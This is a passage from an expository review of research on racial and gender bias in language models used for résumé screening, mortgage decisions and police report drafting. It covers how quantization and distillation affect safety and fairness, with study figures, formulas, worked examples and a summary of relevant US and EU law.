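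Other methods repair the model after quantization. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models*, identify the weights that matter most for safety and retrain the model with pairs of better and worse answers. They report that this restores the original model's level of safety with little loss of usefulness. Al Hakim and colleagues compared this way of choosing weights with their own. With 20% of the weights protected, Chen and Zhang's method gave fewer harmful answers on one test (3.4% compared with 4.8%) but more on another (9.3% compared with 6.7%). Le, in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, works on quantized models that have been trained further, and moves the added weights back towards directions associated with safe behaviour.

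### Repairing a distilled model

A distilled student has no full-precision twin to copy weights from, and its developer may never have published the text it learned from. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, therefore use a substitute text to represent what the student can already do, along with pairs of better and worse answers. They adjust the student's parameters *θ* in a single step:

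$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \beta\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L$$

The gradient ∇*L* shows how to change the parameters so that the model favours the better answers. The matrix *G* measures how strongly each change would alter the model's predictions on the substitute text, and its inverse shrinks the changes that would alter them most. The number *β* sets the step size, and *λ* keeps the calculation stable.

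Shubham and colleagues tested six students with 120 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Scores for ethical judgment improved by 5% to 9% and scores for truthfulness by 2% to 6%, while perplexity rose by at most 1.6%. The ethics and truthfulness scores are a logarithmic measure of how much more probability the model assigns to one answer than another, so a 5% improvement doesn't mean that 5% more answers were right. The results leave out the teachers' scores, so they don't show how much of the loss from distillation the repair recovered. Shubham and colleagues did not test refusals or free-text answers, and their largest student is smaller than most chat models that people run on a laptop.

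## Hiring, lending and policing

Most bias tests measure a model's answers about fictional people. Employers, lenders and police forces use models on real people, who can lose an interview, a loan or a fair hearing because of a biased answer.

Computers influenced such decisions long before chatbots. Credit-scoring models use financial records to estimate whether a borrower will repay, predictive-policing programs use past crime records to predict where crime will happen, and face-recognition systems compare photographs. Developers train each of these for one task. A language model processes free text, so its output can change with a name, dialect or phrasing that a scoring formula doesn't take as input. Evidence about one kind of system is therefore only weak evidence about the other.

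### Ranking and screening résumés

Many employers use AI in hiring, but surveys rarely separate language models from other software. HR Dive cites an industry report in which 65% of recruiters said they used AI of some kind.

A well-known early test used small open-weight models. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, took three models built on Mistral-7B that turn a document into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. If *v*ᵣ is the embedding of a résumé and *v*<sub>d</sub> that of a job description, both scaled to length 1, their similarity is

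$$\text{sim}(r, d) = v_r \cdot v_d$$

Language models can screen résumés by measuring how closely each one matches a job description, which needs less computing than asking a chatbot to write an assessment. Wilson and Caliskan tested this method by putting names typical of Black or White men and women on more than 500 real résumés. They compared the résumés with more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations and selected the closest 10% for each job. The models significantly favoured White names in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. They favoured White men's names over Black men's names in every test.

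The 85.1% is the share of tests in which White names did significantly better, however small the advantage. The result also depended on how common the names were. To reflect the make-up of the American population, the main test used White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large body of web text as the Black men's names. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names instead, the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The main result may therefore be partly due to how common the names were, an effect that would still hurt applicants with rarer names.

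Results differ for newer chatbots. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants for real job postings, and the two applicants in a pair differed only in their names. The table shows some of the results. A positive gap means that the model invited more applicants with White names.

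| Model | Release | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5-turbo invited only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, although two of those results were no longer significant after correction for the number of models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

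Gao and colleagues suggest that alignment training first overcorrected the old bias and later came closer to neutrality. That fits OpenAI's models, but the panel contains only one model from 2023, which isn't enough to establish a trend. Model size doesn't explain the pattern. The largest gap in favour of Black names came from an 8-billion-parameter model, but a 397-billion-parameter model also favoured them, by 1.04 points. An employer who replaces one model with a cheaper one could reverse the direction of the bias without noticing.

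A later audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found no reliable racial gap in five current models' responses to 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. The models rated people one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained significant after correction. In yes-or-no decisions about job applicants, the rate for Black names was 0.2 points lower than the rate for White names, with an interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher.

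When Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models four applications that were identical except for names signalling different races, the models ranked all four equally every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't show whether the models were avoiding racial bias or just found no meaningful difference between the applications. When asked afterwards, the models usually described such requests as fairness tests. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings of applicants with different qualifications, in which each race appeared equally often at each level of quality. The models described those requests as fairness tests only 2% of the time.

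Being listed first moved an applicant up by 0.11 places on average, at least as much as any effect of race that the audit measured. An employer can deal with this by shuffling the order and ranking the applicants again, but shuffling would not remove a preference for certain names.

The audit doesn't prove that the models treat everyone equally. For hiring, its ranking tests were precise enough to rule out the racial penalty reported in an earlier experiment on charitable aid, but for lending and medicine they were not. It also used names as the only sign of race. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models rated a résumé lower when it had a name than when it had none, while others rated it higher. If a penalty for having a name is the same for every group, it creates no gap between groups, but it is still a strange reason to rate an applicant lower.

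### People who follow the model's advice

Many employers leave the final choice to a person, who should catch at least the obvious errors. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations, picking three of five candidates to interview in each round. The researchers first checked that the main candidates' work histories were about equally good, and signalled race through names and membership of student and ethnic associations.

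In a hiring experiment, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or neutral advice. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. They followed the advice whether it matched common stereotypes or contradicted them. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand raised their selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by 13%.

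The design probably makes people look more compliant than they would be with clearly unequal candidates, because following the advice doesn't mean choosing a worse candidate when two résumés are equally good. But employers often have to choose between similar applicants, and a small bias in the model can decide those choices. A reviewer who sees only a handful of recommendations may never notice that the model keeps recommending against one group when applicants are similar.

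Evidence from working recruitment systems is harder to find. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a real platform: recruiters searching by hand, automatic matching, and a combination of the two. Recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than those from matching alone, and more deliberation produced fairer lists. The study tested one platform's matching system, so it doesn't show how a current chatbot would have performed.

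AI may still help employers choose better candidates. *Better Together* (2025) reports that finalists chosen with information from AI-led interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. The pass rate measures candidate quality and doesn't show whether the two methods treated groups equally.

### Mortgage recommendations

Banks mostly use language models for tasks such as customer service or extracting facts from documents. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) acknowledges that letting a model make lending decisions directly is not standard practice. It also predicts that banks will prefer to run open models on their own machines for privacy and compliance, which makes the behaviour of small and compressed models relevant.

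In the best-known experiment, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) gave real American mortgage applications to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, varying only the applicant's stated race and credit score. The August 2025 version of their paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, reports that Black applicants needed a score about 52 points higher than otherwise identical White applicants to get the same approval rate, and about 22 points higher to get the same interest rate. An earlier National Mortgage News article, *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works*, reported a figure of about 120 points for GPT-4, which still circulates.

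The gap was widest for weaker applicants. With GPT-4 Turbo, the study's main model, approval rates differed by 8.5 percentage points at average credit scores and 13.3 points at low ones. Real lenders don't tell an underwriting system the applicant's race, so Bowen and colleagues also used names and cities as indirect signals of race and again found gaps. They also compared the recommendations with the outcomes of real loans. Black and White borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates, so the extra interest the model proposed for Black borrowers didn't reflect extra risk.

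Telling the model to "use no bias" removed the gap in approvals and cut the average gap in interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. This remedy is very easy to apply, but someone has to know that it is needed and check that it works on the model in use. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* found that several open models offered minority applicants worse terms, and adjusted the models' internal processing instead of the prompt. That reduced the average gap between White and Black applicants by about a third, and by up to 70% in the most biased cases.

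By 2026, some open models showed no gap between groups in their answers. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Google's Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved both groups at the same rate and with the same confidence. The researchers repeated their main tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

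Inside Gemma, however, the difference between Black and White names grew from layer to layer. Tripathy and Buckmann calculated the average difference at each layer and added a multiple of it to individual applications while the model processed them:

$$\tilde{h} = h + d\,\alpha\,\mu$$

Here *h* is the model's internal state, *μ* is the average difference between the groups, *d* is +1 or −1 depending on the direction, and *α* sets the strength. At sensitive layers, this change reversed nearly all decisions in one direction and few in the other. The direction in which decisions reversed more often was opposite for Gemma and Qwen. The researchers could also make the model biased by training fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer.

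These results suggest that alignment training had suppressed the association without erasing it. Compression might conceivably weaken the suppression, but Tripathy and Buckmann used 16-bit models and didn't test that. The smallest shift they applied was five times the average difference between the groups, and rounding errors might never move a model that far in that direction.

### Loans from conventional scoring systems

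Most evidence about real automated lending comes from systems that don't use language models. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), Coots, Bartlett and colleagues examined 79,251 personal loans that an American online lender issued in 2019. They compared profits across groups, because loans to different groups should earn similar returns if the lender prices risk accurately. A group whose loans earn more is probably paying too much.

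Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. The lender's system had apparently underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women, so Black borrowers and men got relatively good terms. Coots and colleagues found that adding race and gender to the model would correct these errors, but American lending law forbids it.

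Comparing approval rates alone can mislead, because a lower rate for one group may reflect bias or may reflect lower incomes and heavier debts. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that such risk factors explained most of the racial differences in mortgage denials. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and risk factors that the researchers couldn't observe directly explained at least part of it. Controlled tests of language models avoid this problem by using otherwise identical applications, but they can't show how many real borrowers a model would harm.

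### Police reports and dialect

Police forces already use language models for paperwork. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists Truleo, an American product for police, and Microsoft's Copilot as tools for summarizing incident reports. Truleo's advertised uses include building timelines from case files and recommending next steps in an investigation. Staff at Axon, which sells body cameras and police software, co-wrote *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Ibrahim, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on drafting reports from automatic speech transcripts.

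The strongest evidence of a possible problem comes from the dialect experiments of Hofmann and colleagues. In one, models judged a hypothetical trial in which the only evidence was a statement by the defendant unrelated to the crime. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants whose statement was in African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard American English. In a second version, the defendant had committed murder and the models had to choose between life imprisonment and death. They chose death in 27.7% of cases when the statement was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in standard American English.

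No court decides cases this way, but the experiment affects how to read the newer audits of hiring and lending, because nearly all of them signal race through names. A model that treats applicants named Jamal and Brent equally on a standard résumé could still react to how a suspect or witness talks.

Language models could introduce bias into police reports in several ways. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* warns that a model may summarize similar incidents differently because officers described them in different words. It also warns that generated text tends to intensify the tone of its source, so "raised his voice" might become "was aggressive". *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) adds that a model could repeat victim-blaming language, assume a witness's gender from their job, or fill in an offender's risk assessment in a biased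 way. If a draft is revised many times, a court may also suspect that the police shaped the witness's account.

These warnings describe what could happen but give no rates for how often it does. A fairly simple test would be to give the model two transcripts of the same incident that differ only in dialect, then have people compare the drafts without knowing which transcript each came from. Since January 2026, California has required police to disclose when AI helped write a report and to keep the first draft, which makes later checks easier. In 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union argued that officers shouldn't use AI to draft reports at all.

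### Whether compression changes the decisions

Two of the large studies of quantization included decisions about income or credit. In one, Hua and colleagues asked models whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, varying the person's race or gender, and whether a borrower will default, varying the borrower's age or gender. They used 1,000 questions of each kind and compared the models' error rates between groups. Quantization barely changed the average scores.

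At 4 bits, the models became noticeably more uncertain about some individual credit answers and less uncertain about others, so a steady average may hide changes for particular borrowers. By contrast, almost nothing changed in a test on stigmatized groups, with questions such as whether to keep children away from a household that includes an autistic person. The models were nearly certain that they should answer "can't tell", an option that a hiring tool doesn't have when it must shortlist ten people.

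Marcuzzi and colleagues measured larger changes. The gap in their income test is the difference between how often the model predicts a high income for men and for women. The table shows this gap in percentage points for the two ordinary chat models.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full precision | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| AWQ, 8-bit | 0.6 | 7.0 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| AWQ, 3-bit | 9.9 | 8.0 |
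| GPTQ, 8-bit | 13.8 | 4.0 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The paper concludes that quantization makes decisions less fair. Across its four models, the gap rose in 19 of 28 quantized versions and fell in only seven. But of the nine significant changes, six were rises and three were falls, and the Llama model was fairest at 4 bits and least fair at 8, which is hard to explain by rounding alone. The test also has only 200 prompts. If half concern women, one changed answer moves the gap by about a percentage point. And because the gap can't go below zero, random changes will mostly look like new bias when it starts close to zero.

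Two further tests help explain when compression matters. In the first, models judged people one at a time in 70 yes-or-no scenarios, and compression changed the differences between groups in the probability of "yes" by less than 2 points. In the second, models had to pick which of several people should receive a benefit or decline to choose. Stronger quantization made them decline less often and widened the differences between groups. As with the ambiguous questions in BBQ, compression did harm when the model had to refrain from choosing between people. An employer might therefore do better to have a compressed model check each applicant against fixed criteria than to ask it to pick the best of ten.

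All these prompts were hypothetical, and none of the studies compared an original model with its compressed copy in a system making decisions about real applicants.

### A small change in an invented company

Suppose a company uses a model to select applicants from two groups of 1,000, then replaces it with a compressed version. A U.S. federal guideline treats a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of possible discrimination.

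| | Before compression | After compression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selected from group A | 300 | 310 |
| Selected from group B | 270 | 240 |
| Overall selection rate | 28.5% | 27.5% |
| Rate for B divided by rate for A | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The overall rate has barely moved, but the ratio has dropped below 0.8. As few as 40 changed decisions out of 2,000 could produce this result. Chance could easily explain the difference between the groups before compression, but a gap as large as the one afterwards would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The changes could equally have brought the groups closer together, and the company would not have noticed that either if it only tracked the overall rate.

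A smaller employer would have trouble detecting the problem. With 100 applicants in each group, 31 and 24 selections give the same ratio of 0.77, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time. The employer would need roughly 630 applicants per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The ratio is also only a first warning, because it doesn't show whether the two groups were equally qualified. Coots and colleagues describe the same weakness in lending.

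### More decisions and shared errors

Low cost could do more harm than compression because it affects how many decisions a model makes. A résumé is about 1,000 tokens, so at the average price American businesses paid for tokens in September 2026, a model could read 1,000 résumés for 68 cents. Wilson and Caliskan noted in 2024 that low cost and ease of use made language models attractive to companies that had never used AI in hiring.

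The number of people a biased model harms is roughly the number of decisions times the gap between groups. With GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 percentage points, 10,000 Black applicants would receive 212 fewer invitations than 10,000 identical White applicants. If a newer model halved the gap but screened ten times as many applicants, the loss would rise to 1,060 invitations. A new quantization method would have to widen the original gap fivefold to cause the same loss among 10,000 applicants.

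Many of the new users will also be less able to check the results. A shop that downloads a free 4-bit model has none of the lawyers, statisticians and years of records that a large bank has, and it may not know who made the file.

Employers that share a model can also repeatedly reject the same people by mistake. Suppose a good candidate applies to five employers, each of which wrongly rejects one good candidate in ten. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject this candidate is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five use the same model in the same way, the chance could be as high as one in ten, even though each employer's error rate is unchanged. Candidates who are repeatedly rejected may never find out why.

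Real employers use different prompts and hire for different jobs, so their errors would overlap only partly. An effect of list order would not follow an applicant from one company to the next, but a reaction to the applicant's name or style could. For example, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models preferred résumés they had written to equally good résumés written by people, with a self-preference bias of 67% to 82% across major models. If most employers in a field used one popular model, applicants who wrote their own résumés would be at a disadvantage nearly everywhere.

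### Human decisions as the comparison

Human decisions are biased too. In a field experiment with about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, employers contacted applicants with White names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with Black names. An older experiment in Boston and Chicago found a gap of about 3.2 points. Most of the models that Gao and colleagues tested did not favor applicants with White names, so replacing a biased recruiter with one of them might help Black applicants. Percentage-point gaps for models and employers are only roughly comparable, though, because models may select applicants far more often than employers do.

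Models are also much easier to test than people. In the racial part of the audit by Gao and colleagues, each model judged about 48,000 profiles, and nobody could show a recruiter the same résumé that many times under different names. Repeating the test at 500 tokens per profile would cost about $16 at the average price for September 2026. Cheaper models make testing cheaper, and an employer could run the same test before and after compression. A developer can also correct one model and send the correction to every user, while retraining thousands of managers takes years.

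This argument supports testing models more than it supports trusting them untested. A test that finds no bias applies only to the model, prompt and kind of signal tested. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models nearly always recognized an obvious audit, so such a test may show less bias than the models would display in ordinary use. The choice is also rarely between a person and a model, since people who work with a model tend to adopt its preferences. Human prejudice varies between employers, so a rejected applicant has some chance elsewhere.

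### What the law requires

Anti-discrimination law generally applies to a decision whether a person, a formula or a language model made it. Coots and colleagues explain that American lending law forbids both deliberate unequal treatment and neutral practices that disadvantage a group without a good reason. Once a borrower shows that a practice produces a significant gap, the lender must justify the practice, and courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to cases over neutral practices, but private lawsuits can continue.

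The most important lawsuit for hiring is Mobley v. Workday. Workday sells screening software to many of the largest American companies. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling doesn't decide whether the claims are true. If they succeed, a software supplier could be liable for errors repeated across many employers.

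Few laws require anyone to look for bias in advance, as Wilson and Caliskan pointed out in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (April 2025). New York City is an exception. Since July 2023, employers there have needed an independent bias audit from the past year for any tool that largely replaces or substantially assists human judgment in hiring. Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026 and requires employers to tell workers when they use AI, but it doesn't require an audit.

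The EU's AI Act classes many systems for recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement as high-risk, whatever their size, so this rule can cover small models that fall below the Act's compute threshold. Suppliers must assess such systems before selling them and monitor them afterwards. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

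None of these laws lists compression as a reason to retest a system. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that wasn't foreseen in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A supplier that had planned and tested a 4-bit version would probably not need a new assessment. One might be required if another company quantizes the approved system itself, and that company would then take on the supplier's duties. But the company may have to test the compressed version just to find out whether compression has affected compliance.

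In New York City, an employer that switches to a compressed model halfway through the year might try to rely on the existing audit, since the law sets a time limit but has no rule on numerical precision. California gives employers a stronger reason to repeat the test, because under its employment regulations of October 2025, the quality, scope and recency of bias testing can count as evidence when an applicant sues. An audit of the full-precision model would be a poor defence if the employer had used an untested 4-bit copy to reject the applicant.
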